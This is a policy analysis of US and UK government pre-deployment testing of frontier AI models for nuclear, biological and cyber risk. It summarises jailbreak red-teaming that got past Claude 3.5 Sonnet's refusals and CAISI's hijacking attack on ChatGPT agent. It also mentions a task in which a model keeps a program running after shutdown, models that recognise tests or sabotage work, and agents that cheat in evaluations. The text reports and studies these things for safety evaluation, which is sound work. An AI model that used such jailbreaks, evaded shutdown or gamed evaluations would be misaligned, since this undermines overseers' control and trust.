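The government began testing AI for nuclear risk before Biden's memorandum. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile, started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported in November that the pilot had moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would run until February 2025. Anthropic believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a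 top secret environment.

The memorandum therefore seems to have made official a role NNSA had already taken on because of its expertise. In the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, Jill Hruby, then NNSA's administrator, cited the department's unusual combination of science and national security work and its laboratories' technical resources.

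These tests took place after Anthropic had released the models, Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. Biden's deadlines also suggest that classified tests would be hard to fit into a typical testing window. He gave the Energy Department up to 30 days to finish its initial nuclear evaluations, starting when NNSA received the model at the right classification level. Getting the model onto a secure system would take extra time. By comparison, CAISI had one week for its biology tests of Claude Opus 4.5.

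Neither Anthropic nor NNSA published the red-teaming results. Both said the government's expertise was essential, and both had some interest in saying so. NNSA was describing its own mission, and Anthropic was looking for government customers and had launched a partnership the week before to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. They may well be right, but the public cannot compare what an open test and a classified test found in the same model.

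After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than a topic such as nuclear energy or medicine. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company*, dates the announcement to the week before 25 August 2025.

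NNSA and Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts rather than real examples, because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they used more than 300 prompts. NNSA confirmed which prompts should count as harmful, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

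In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. That is too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of 80. Almost all real conversations with a chatbot are harmless, so at that rate false alarms could far outnumber real warnings.

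Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

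The project shows that an agency can turn some of its secret knowledge into something a company can use. NNSA could describe what a worrying conversation looks like without revealing how a weapon works. Anthropic can look for such conversations all year round, and it planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. However, the classifier is a safeguard and can't measure how much weapons information a new model can provide, so NNSA or someone with similar knowledge still has to test that.

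The division of work also explains why nuclear risk hardly appears in accounts of CAISI's tests. A better-qualified agency covered nuclear risk, so CAISI could spend its few days on other domains.

### "Demonstrable risks": the mandate of June 2025

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, gave CAISI its name and new instructions (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He told CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that might threaten national security and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

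These are the first three items on Biden's list. The fourth, autonomy, no longer appeared, and neither did discrimination and bias. Biden's memorandum was still formally in force, so for the next year CAISI had two sets of instructions. The memorandum ought to have carried more weight than Lutnick's press statement, but Lutnick ran the department and Biden was no longer in office.

Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". He may have meant that a tester can show the danger in a controlled experiment. He probably didn't mean that the harm must already have happened, because biosecurity is on the list, and the evidence there comes mostly from question sets and trials with volunteers.

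On that reading, part of autonomy qualifies. Testers can put a model on an isolated network and see whether it manages to copy itself to another machine. If it does, the result is hard to dispute. What a model tends to do is much harder to demonstrate. A model that behaves well may have recognised the test, as the results on Opus 4.6 suggest, and one that sabotages work in a simulated company may have treated the simulation as a game. A sceptical official or a developer could dismiss either result as undemonstrated.

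The word "demonstrable" may also have been a political signal that the administration did not want to deal with speculative dangers. If so, it disadvantages any risk whose worst case lies in the future, even though a warning before release would be most useful for those risks.

The mandate doesn't forbid work on autonomy. The phrase "such as" leaves the list open, and a model that attacks computers without instructions could count as a cyber risk. The Department of Commerce also told CAISI to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems from hostile countries. Looking for hidden bad behavior in a Chinese model takes many of the same skills as looking for it in an American one. CAISI has continued some related research, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* includes a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

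The few tests with published dates are consistent with CAISI retreating from autonomy testing. For both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the dated CAISI work was on biology and the dated UK AISI work was on misalignment. But that is only two models, and the two bodies may have agreed to specialise. CAISI's official description still includes the phrase "demonstrable risks".

### The agreements of May 2026

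CAISI signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements support testing in classified environments, which is slightly at odds with Lutnick's instruction that CAISI lead unclassified evaluations. The most likely explanation is that CAISI arranges access and runs the unclassified tests, while agencies in TRAINS run the classified ones. A developer could then negotiate with one office instead of with each agency separately.

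Developers give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, and classified testing makes these models more useful. NNSA's physicists, for instance, would learn little about what a model knows if it refused every question about weapons. But a version without refusals would be dangerous if it leaked, so the developer has to trust the government's security as well as its judgement.

In its announcement, NIST did not specify which domain comes first or how many days testers get. The agreements were "drafted with the flexibility required to rapidly respond" to progress in AI, which leaves those decisions to whoever directs CAISI at the time.

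CAISI's leadership has changed often. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days, and that the replacement resigned a few months later. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, reported in October that Lutnick had meanwhile invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. It also reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. If the report is right, a cyber official had a direct say in what CAISI did while the government was expanding its cyber testing.

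### Biology without a security clearance

Private groups already test for biological weapons risks, so the nuclear case doesn't show that only governments can do this kind of testing. Neither SecureBio's tests nor Anthropic's trial with molecular biologists requires classified information in principle. A virologist doesn't need a security clearance to tell whether a model gives good advice about a laboratory problem.

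Biden's memorandum also suggests that officials saw some value in open biology tests, because it asked for them first. It put biosecurity on CAISI's unclassified list and called for tests within 180 days, but for classified chem-bio testing it called for only a plan and a pilot project.

Biology probably differs from nuclear weapons because of where the knowledge came from. Governments developed nuclear weapons in secret and have kept much of the detail secret since. Biology developed largely in universities, hospitals and companies, which publish most of what they learn. Someone who has spent years growing viruses for vaccine research knows a lot about which steps go wrong and can write test questions about them.

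Private testers can also partly deal with dangerous answers by keeping their questions confidential and showing the results only to the developer. This doesn't depend on the state, but confidentiality is easier to breach than classification, and the penalties for breaching it are lighter.

Outside experts know much less about who might use the model. They can show that it helps a trained biologist with a difficult task, but they may not know whether any group willing to attempt an attack has trained biologists, or has already solved that problem another way. They may also build a good test of a step that has never stopped anyone. Intelligence agencies could correct both mistakes if they had the right information, but they won't have any on, for example, a small group that has avoided attention.

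If biology tests are classified, other countries might mistake research into how AI could help make biological weapons for a programme to make them, which an international treaty has banned since 1975. According to a summary by the Center for Health Security (2024), a research group at Johns Hopkins University, Biden's memorandum required the plan for classified tests to include safeguards against this misunderstanding. Biden set no such condition for tests of AI's nuclear risks, and the US openly has nuclear weapons anyway.

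So the claim that only states can do the testing is strong for nuclear risk but fairly weak for biology, where an outside expert could run most of a test and a cleared official could help choose the questions and interpret the results. This affects the order of testing. In the previous section's invented example, chem-bio came first because a government test would catch 60% of the dangers that the developer missed. If outside testers were good enough to bring that figure below 40%, cyber would come first.

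## The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1 in late 2024

Two joint reports from late 2024 show what CAISI (then called US AISI) and UK AISI managed to do before a release. In November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) did the same for o1, which OpenAI had released on the 5th. The two bodies ran separate tests, helped each other interpret the results, and gave each developer initial findings before release.

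The testers said their access was limited but didn't publish how long either testing window lasted. In each window, staff had to run trial versions of the tests on practice tasks, check the results for faults, correct their prompts and software, run the full set and write up the findings. With o1, some faults remained after the full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again.

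### What each body tested

The two bodies tested both models on biology, cyber, and "software and AI development", the reports' closest category to autonomy. They tested safeguards only for Sonnet.

The table gives the best comparison model's score in brackets. The testers compared the upgraded Sonnet with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, though not every test included all three. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models.

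| Domain | Tester | Test | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | CAISI | 1,166 multiple-choice questions in five sets | Well below human experts on three sets | Below human experts on four sets |
| Biology | UK AISI | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Cyber | CAISI | 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber | UK AISI | 47 hacking challenges, non-expert level | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
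| Cyber | UK AISI | The same challenges, apprentice level | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| Software and AI development | CAISI | Nine machine-learning tasks | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software and AI development | UK AISI | Software engineering tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| Software and AI development | UK AISI | Machine-learning tasks | 5% (0%) | 2% (2%) |
| Software and AI development | UK AISI | General reasoning tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
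| Safeguards | Both | Harmful requests with jailbreaks | Most jailbreaks worked | Not tested |

For biology, CAISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical research, such as how to fix a failing laboratory protocol. CAISI gave the models biology software for two of the five question sets, because the human experts had tools for those sets too. With the software, Sonnet slightly beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

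CAISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions for o1 so that it had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores mostly fell, which suggests that models had gained some of their marks by ruling out wrong options. But many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as 380 when the correct length was 379, so the stricter format may have understated what o1 could do.

In the cyber challenges, a model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. Both bodies counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This is reasonable when an attacker can easily check whether an attempt worked, but it raises the scores. On CAISI's 40 challenges, Sonnet's average success rate for a single attempt was 26.5%. None of the models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

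Experts graded UK AISI's challenges by the skill they required. In the Sonnet tests, 43 of the 47 challenges were at the level of either a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, or an "apprentice", who has one to three years of experience in the field.

UK AISI staff then helped Sonnet with three tasks it had failed, to see how much assistance it needed. In one, they told Sonnet how to attack a website through its cookies and gave it an outline of the code, but it still couldn't write a working attack. This result is more informative than a failure without help, which could mean that the model needed only one hint to succeed.

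In CAISI's software tasks, a model had to improve another AI model and was scored from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best human result). The testers included this domain partly because a model that can't hack might still help someone build one that can. UK AISI used 14 kinds of task, just over half of them adapted from METR's. In one task from the o1 tests, which comes close to escaping oversight, the model has to make sure that a program keeps writing a value to a file after someone has shut the model down, while an adversary tries to stop the program. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts and Sonnet in 21%. The task measures whether a model can do this when told to, not whether it would try unprompted.

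### Why only one model had its safeguards tested

The tests of Sonnet's safeguards used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Without a jailbreak, 98% of Sonnet's answers to CAISI's harmful requests got the lowest mark for helpfulness, 1 out of 5. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half of its answers got 4 or 5. UK AISI reused, unchanged, a jailbreak it had developed for the June version of Sonnet. The new version complied with 78% of one set of requests on the first attempt, and with 98% within five attempts.

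The two bodies didn't explain why they left safeguards out of the o1 tests. They said their version of o1 lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, so a jailbreak that worked on it might have failed on the released model. This is probably the best explanation, but they mentioned it as a general limit on their results and didn't connect it to the missing test. Running the full set of tests twice may also have used up the time.

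OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) doesn't settle the question. It mentions the government tests but omits their results. It also reports OpenAI's own tests of o1's resistance to jailbreaks, so the government testers may have been willing to leave that testing to the company.

### How much the scores mean

US AISI and UK AISI called their Sonnet findings preliminary in the public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and said more time and resources could have broadened them. In both full reports, they expected users to find ways of getting more out of the models than the testers had. They had also spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a person to do it, so a determined user could try for longer.

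The problem was worse for o1. The early version that the testers received often made mistakes in calling software tools and formatting its output, so they had to build workarounds. In one UK AISI test, models had to complete tasks with tools that might contain bugs. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, while its predecessor o1-preview succeeded in 73%. The drop looks more like a fault in the early version than a loss of reasoning ability. UK AISI said it could not estimate the most o1 could do in cyber, "given the time constraints and limitations of this testing exercise", and that it would have learned more from further elicitation and probing by hand. It published no hand-guided attempts by o1 like the three it had made with Sonnet.

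Some of CAISI's data also suggests that o1 might have scored higher on the cyber tests with a higher message limit. Each attempt ended after 100 messages. Halving that limit would have lowered Sonnet's score by less than one percentage point, so extra messages probably wouldn't have helped it much. But o1 kept solving challenges after the other models had levelled off.

The upgraded Sonnet appears in both reports, first as the model under test and then as a comparison for o1, so its two sets of scores give a rough idea of how stable these tests are. Its score fell from 57% to 49% on CAISI's machine-learning tasks and rose from 36% to 46% on UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking challenges. On a single UK AISI task, building a fake service to steal users' access keys, its score rose from 20% to 60%.

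Anthropic hadn't changed the model between the two reports. Some of the difference comes from chance and some from the set-up. For example, CAISI had doubled the number of attempts at each machine-learning task, and its second average covered eight tasks instead of nine. The rise on apprentice-level challenges is consistent with Sonnet solving five of 14 the first time and six of 13 the second. A gap of ten points between two models in these reports may therefore mean very little.

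The full report also gives o1's apprentice-level score as both 46% and 36%. The public summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, uses 36%, which makes o1 look weaker than Sonnet, while 46% would make them equal. UK AISI counted 13 challenges at this level. Six out of 13 is 46%, and no whole number out of 13 gives 36%, so 46% fits better.

### What the testers left out or kept secret

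The gaps in the public record are large:

- **Biology at UK AISI.** UK AISI withheld its findings on both models.
- **Biological weapons.** CAISI tested help with ordinary research and did not test what the models knew about weapons.
- **Chemistry.** Neither body published a test of chemical skill. Chemical weapons came up only among the harmful requests used to test Sonnet's safeguards.
- **Nuclear and radiological risk.** There were no tests, which fits the American division of work, since the Energy Department's weapons experts were already testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
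- **Manipulation.** There were no tests, although UK AISI's list of priorities that October included whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs.
- **A model's own tendencies.** Neither body published a test of whether a model would deceive people, sabotage work or resist control without being told to.
- **Parts of cyber.** UK AISI had named nine relevant skills. In the Sonnet tests it left out three of them: tricking people into giving access, writing malicious code, and knowledge of critical infrastructure such as power networks. It also had no challenges at the level of a state's hackers.

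UK AISI's silence on biology matters most because its later figures look less reassuring than CAISI's did. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024 and the chemistry experts in the third quarter of that year.

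So on UK AISI's own questions, some models had overtaken the experts before either joint report came out. CAISI reported that Sonnet was well below human experts on three of its five question sets. The two results are compatible because CAISI's questions included reading scientific figures and planning long laboratory procedures, while UK AISI's covered more general knowledge and experiment design. But someone who read only the public reports would have thought that models were further behind the experts than UK AISI's results suggested.

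By 2025 the best models were beating the biology baseline by about 60%, which implies they got roughly 61% of the questions right. They were up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In late 2024 UK AISI first saw models write experimental protocols that its assessors judged accurate, and later work showed that such protocols were feasible in a real laboratory. The models still struggled with the full process of designing a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering.

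The 2024 cyber scores are out of date too. UK AISI's *Trends Report* put models' average success on apprentice-level tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The 36% for Sonnet isn't directly comparable, because it counts success in any of ten attempts. The institute had also changed its definition of an apprentice to someone with less than a year's experience. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, and cyber results changed again in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

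### Severe risks or ready-made tests

The tested domains match those in President Biden's October 2024 memorandum quite closely, but he signed it two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet. CAISI therefore chose its domains for Sonnet before it received those instructions, although its staff may have seen a draft. The memorandum seems to have confirmed what CAISI was already doing, much as it did for the Energy Department's nuclear tests.

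Secret knowledge doesn't seem to have determined which risks were tested either. For o1, CAISI had help from the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency on hacking, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security on biology. The cyber experts read records of the models' attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were. Their comments would have helped CAISI interpret the results, but the challenges were public and a university could have run them.

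UK AISI's rule in October 2024 was to focus on the risks with the greatest potential for harm. This explains why the tests covered biology and cyber but not bias. It explains less well what the testers did within each domain. If severity had been the only consideration, CAISI would have asked about biological weapons before asking about tables in research papers, and UK AISI would have tested the models' knowledge of power networks before giving them small website puzzles.

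Testers with little time may instead have used whatever they could run straight away. All four of CAISI's published test sets came from outside researchers and were already public. CAISI improved them, fixed bugs and dropped four of the 13 machine-learning tasks because they took too long to set up, but it didn't have to write a test from scratch. It reused three of the sets on o1 six weeks later. UK AISI also had its hacking challenges ready, and it admitted that automated tests may be a poor way to measure some of the skills it left out, such as tricking people. Those skills need studies with volunteers or long sessions with experts, which are hard to fit into a short testing period.

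This would also explain why the two bodies' tests overlapped. UK AISI wanted to avoid duplicating work done elsewhere, but both bodies tested Sonnet for hacking, software skills and resistance to jailbreaks, and CAISI used one of UK AISI's jailbreaks. Some overlap is useful for checking results. But time before each release was limited, and two bodies choosing purely by severity might have divided the work to cover more of the dangerous skills.

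However, the testers also had ready-made tests they didn't use. UK AISI had already built a quick test for biased career advice. In October and November 2024, US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore AISI ran public tests together on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, including a test of its abilities in fourteen languages. They were practising how to test jointly and didn't expect new findings, but the exercise shows they could run such tests at short notice. None of these tests appears in the reports on Sonnet and o1.

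The safeguards tests provide a clearer comparison. Both bodies took requests from HarmBench, a public collection that covers a broad range of harms. They could have used all of it with little extra work, so availability can't explain why they kept only the requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, cybercrime and illegal activities. The choice isn't a perfect match with UK AISI's rule, because illegal activities are not always severe.

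UK AISI had also written a private set of 115 questions asking for help with crimes. The Home Office had suggested some of them and reworded others, so it was already shaping tests for criminal misuse before the government created a team to work on it in February 2025.

The testers probably chose domains by how severe the harm could be, and chose what to do within each domain by which tests were ready. These two influences are hard to separate completely, because someone had to decide earlier to build each ready-made test. UK AISI had arranged for experts to write 32 private hacking challenges, which suggests that it had judged cyber important long before it received Sonnet. CAISI's borrowed tests show less about its priorities, since other people had decided to make them.

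The two bodies hold better evidence internally. UK AISI writes its test plans before it receives a model, and those plans would show whether it had wanted to cover a domain but had no test for it. Records of staff hours would help show how much time each domain received. On severity alone, chem-bio should have received the most. In the public reports, the cyber testing looks the most thorough, with results from both bodies and manual probing, but that impression could easily change if the withheld biology tests were public.

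Outsiders can also watch what governments do when the availability of tests and the severity of risks conflict. Availability matters more if governments soon add a newly published test for a minor harm to their pre-deployment tests because it is cheap and reliable, and severity matters more if they spend months building a test for a severe risk that has none. There is some sign that UK AISI gives severity more weight. By December 2025 it was reporting results from tests of whether models can copy themselves to other machines or deliberately do badly in an evaluation, neither of which had appeared in the joint reports.

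## Biological risk and the developers' own thresholds, 2025 to 2026

In late 2024, the government testers' published biology work mostly measured how well models answered questions. By August 2025, UK AISI had spent months trying to get past the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons, and both government bodies had done similar work on Anthropic's models. The developers' threshold frameworks explain much of this change.

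### How a threshold framework works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a threshold framework, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, gives a fairly clear account of the steps. OpenAI considers harms that could kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion in a single incident. Its staff work out how a model might contribute to such a harm, then sort capabilities into tiers. Chem-bio has three:

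1. The model gives little more help than a search engine would, or gives experts minor help.
2. The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
3. The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

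Before a release, OpenAI runs quick tests that stand in for these abilities. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached the next tier, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. So OpenAI also looks at slower evidence, such as expert red-teaming and tests by outside organisations, and makes an overall judgement. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards or hold the model back.

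OpenAI treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. It has also treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, even though it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it. Under such a rule, a reassuring result from a government tester must be very convincing to make any difference.

### Three developers' lists

Two of the four policies in the table are OpenAI's. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own standards, and OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April.

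| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chem-bio | In both policies | Two levels: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones | Yes |
| Cyber | In both policies | No formal threshold in 2025 | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological | Left the main list in 2025; in the 2026 policy, but with no tiers of its own | In the 2025 thresholds, but not in CB-1 or CB-2 | Yes; the 2024 version named only biosecurity |
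| Persuasion | Dropped in 2025; returned in the 2026 policy, still without firm tiers | None | Added in September 2025 |
| Autonomy | "AI self-improvement" replaced "model autonomy" in 2025; loss of control added in 2026 | Automated research and sabotage by a model | AI research and misalignment; the general autonomy heading of 2024 has gone |

Google DeepMind's 2024 domains come from the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The later domains come from an unofficial summary, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, so they are a little less certain.

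Persuasion is the risk whose status has changed most. OpenAI tracked it from 2023 until April 2025. Since then, according to The Decoder, the company has required a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion fits the last condition badly because its harm tends to build up slowly. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticised the company for downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Google DeepMind started tracking persuasion five months after OpenAI stopped. OpenAI reintroduced it in 2026 as "harmful manipulation", but only in the policy it wrote for regulators, where it called its approach exploratory. The company thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release.

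OpenAI names nuclear weapons development as a danger but says that nobody can fully study it outside a classified setting, so its own staff can't properly test for it. Its chemical and biological tests concentrate on biology, where it expects the worst harm.

On autonomy, all three companies now focus on narrower dangers, such as a model that speeds up AI research or works against its developer. OpenAI put models that copy themselves among its "research categories", which The Decoder describes as risks the company doesn't yet understand well or can't yet test for properly. Most of OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are also still exploratory.

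OpenAI's five conditions resemble the governments' criteria. CAISI's June 2025 mandate was about "demonstrable" risks, and UK AISI's May 2025 agenda favoured risks that advanced AI particularly worsens. OpenAI published first, in April, but that is weak evidence that anyone copied it. All three had limited staff and needed dangers they could measure, so they could easily have reached similar rules separately.

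### When an outside result can change a decision

Suppose UK AISI gets a new model a week before launch, and OpenAI's own tests put it just below tier 2 in biology. The institute's biologists then find that the model reliably helps beginners correct their mistakes. Under its policy, OpenAI would have to reconsider the tier and might have to finish new safeguards, which could delay the launch.

If OpenAI had already decided to treat the model as tier 2, the same finding would change very little, because the company would be building those safeguards anyway. But if the testers found that the safeguards didn't work, OpenAI would have to fix them.

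Now suppose the institute finds that the model is unusually good at changing people's political opinions. OpenAI has no firm tier for this ability. Its staff might take the result seriously and watch for influence campaigns after release, but the policy does not clearly require them to act before launch.

Testers who want to affect a release therefore have a reason to switch to testing safeguards once a company treats a threshold as crossed. In April 2026, Google DeepMind gave testers more thresholds to test by adding "tracked capability levels", which require some assessment and protection before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

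Thresholds can't be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in 2025, yet UK AISI and CAISI both tested Claude Opus 4.5's cyber capabilities that November. UK AISI says its work on safeguards is meant to help developers strengthen their systems and to help governments understand the risks. A government can use what it learns about a model to prepare its own defences, whatever the developer decides.

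### The biology tests of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against misuse for weapons. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as "High" in biology, a level that corresponds to tier 2. Both companies acted as a precaution because they could not rule out that their models were that dangerous, though neither had established that they were.

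From then on, it was more useful for outsiders to test whether the protections worked. On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of what the government testers had done.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that UK AISI began working on biological safeguards in May. The work continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute looked for ways past the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tried again. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining the classifiers used to detect dangerous conversations.

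OpenAI gave the testers unfinished versions of the safeguards, models that would answer dangerous questions, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations, none of which ordinary users get. It also stopped the system from banning their accounts. This made the work faster, but a real attacker would have found some of the weaknesses much harder to discover. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Breaking the whole system then took sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing such an attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they succeeded.

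CAISI's work with OpenAI that summer focused on cybersecurity and had little to do with biology. Its staff looked for ways an attacker could take over ChatGPT agent while someone else was using it. They found two new vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but did its red-teaming on the released version, so this was only partly a pre-deployment test. The focus of the work fits the mandate CAISI had received in June, which put cybersecurity first.

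Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the company's misuse classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and kept finding weaknesses afterwards. One discovery led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards instead of fixing only that weakness. Anthropic gave the testers models at every level of protection, from none to the full set, and shared the classifiers' scores so that the testers could see how close each attempt had come to succeeding. The teams were in contact every day at critical points.

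This was a large change from late 2024, when UK AISI reused an old jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and neither body tested o1's safeguards. OpenAI wrote that its collaboration with UK AISI was deliberately not tied to a single launch, which largely solved the problem of short testing windows. The institute had at least six weeks before ChatGPT agent was released, compared with eight days for the part of its Opus 4.5 work with known dates later that year. Testing that isn't tied to one launch suits safeguards better than capabilities, because a company can use much the same filter on several models, while each new model may have new skills.

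UK AISI also tested for biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies". The institute's staff could use their own methods, but the company's policies determined what counted as a failure. This is some of the clearest evidence that developers' policies shape government tests. If OpenAI's policies allowed something dangerous, the institute could have found that the safeguards worked very well and still missed the danger.

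The companies chose what to publish, and both had reasons to present the work as a success. Neither mentioned delaying a release because of it. Because both posts are about safeguards, they also don't show that capability testing had stopped. OpenAI said CAISI had been testing its models' chem-bio capabilities for more than a year, and CAISI later tested Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on biology. The testers had probably added safeguards testing to their capability testing and shifted only part of their effort to it.

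Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Evidence that such a model could help an expert make a new weapon would now matter far more than further evidence that it could help a beginner with a known one. To find out whether it can help experts in this way, testers need to work with very skilled people on problems without published answers. A government's weapons specialists may have more to add to that work than to ordinary laboratory questions.

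### A trial with 153 novices

The best way to find out whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory is to test them there. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

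Participants spent eight weeks on five tasks that modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The main measure was the share of participants who finished all three core tasks, which was 5.2% in the group with AI and 6.6% in the group without it.

That is four people against five, so the result is very weak evidence about whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

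Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

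The comparison is close to the one in OpenAI's tier 2, which is based on how much a model adds to the tools of 2021. The trial doesn't establish that the precautions of 2025 were unnecessary. Its range includes both no benefit and more than a doubling, and the policy gives no number for "meaningful" help. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial does show that a model can beat experts on written questions and still be of limited use to a beginner in a laboratory.

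No government could run a trial like this during a testing window. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, while CAISI had one week for its biology tests of Opus 4.5. More staff and money could increase the number of participants, but cells would still take days to grow, and beginners would still need time to fail and try again. The researchers also changed the set of models during the trial, adding GPT-5 when it came out in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By the time they published the results in February 2026, Anthropic had also released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

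Testers can shorten the work by asking for written plans, as Anthropic did in its three-day trial with molecular biologists, but then they don't learn whether the plans would work. Long trials are more useful between releases. If one showed that models with a certain score on troubleshooting questions gave people very little practical help, testers with only a few days could better interpret the next model's score. They would have to repeat the trial fairly often, because both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

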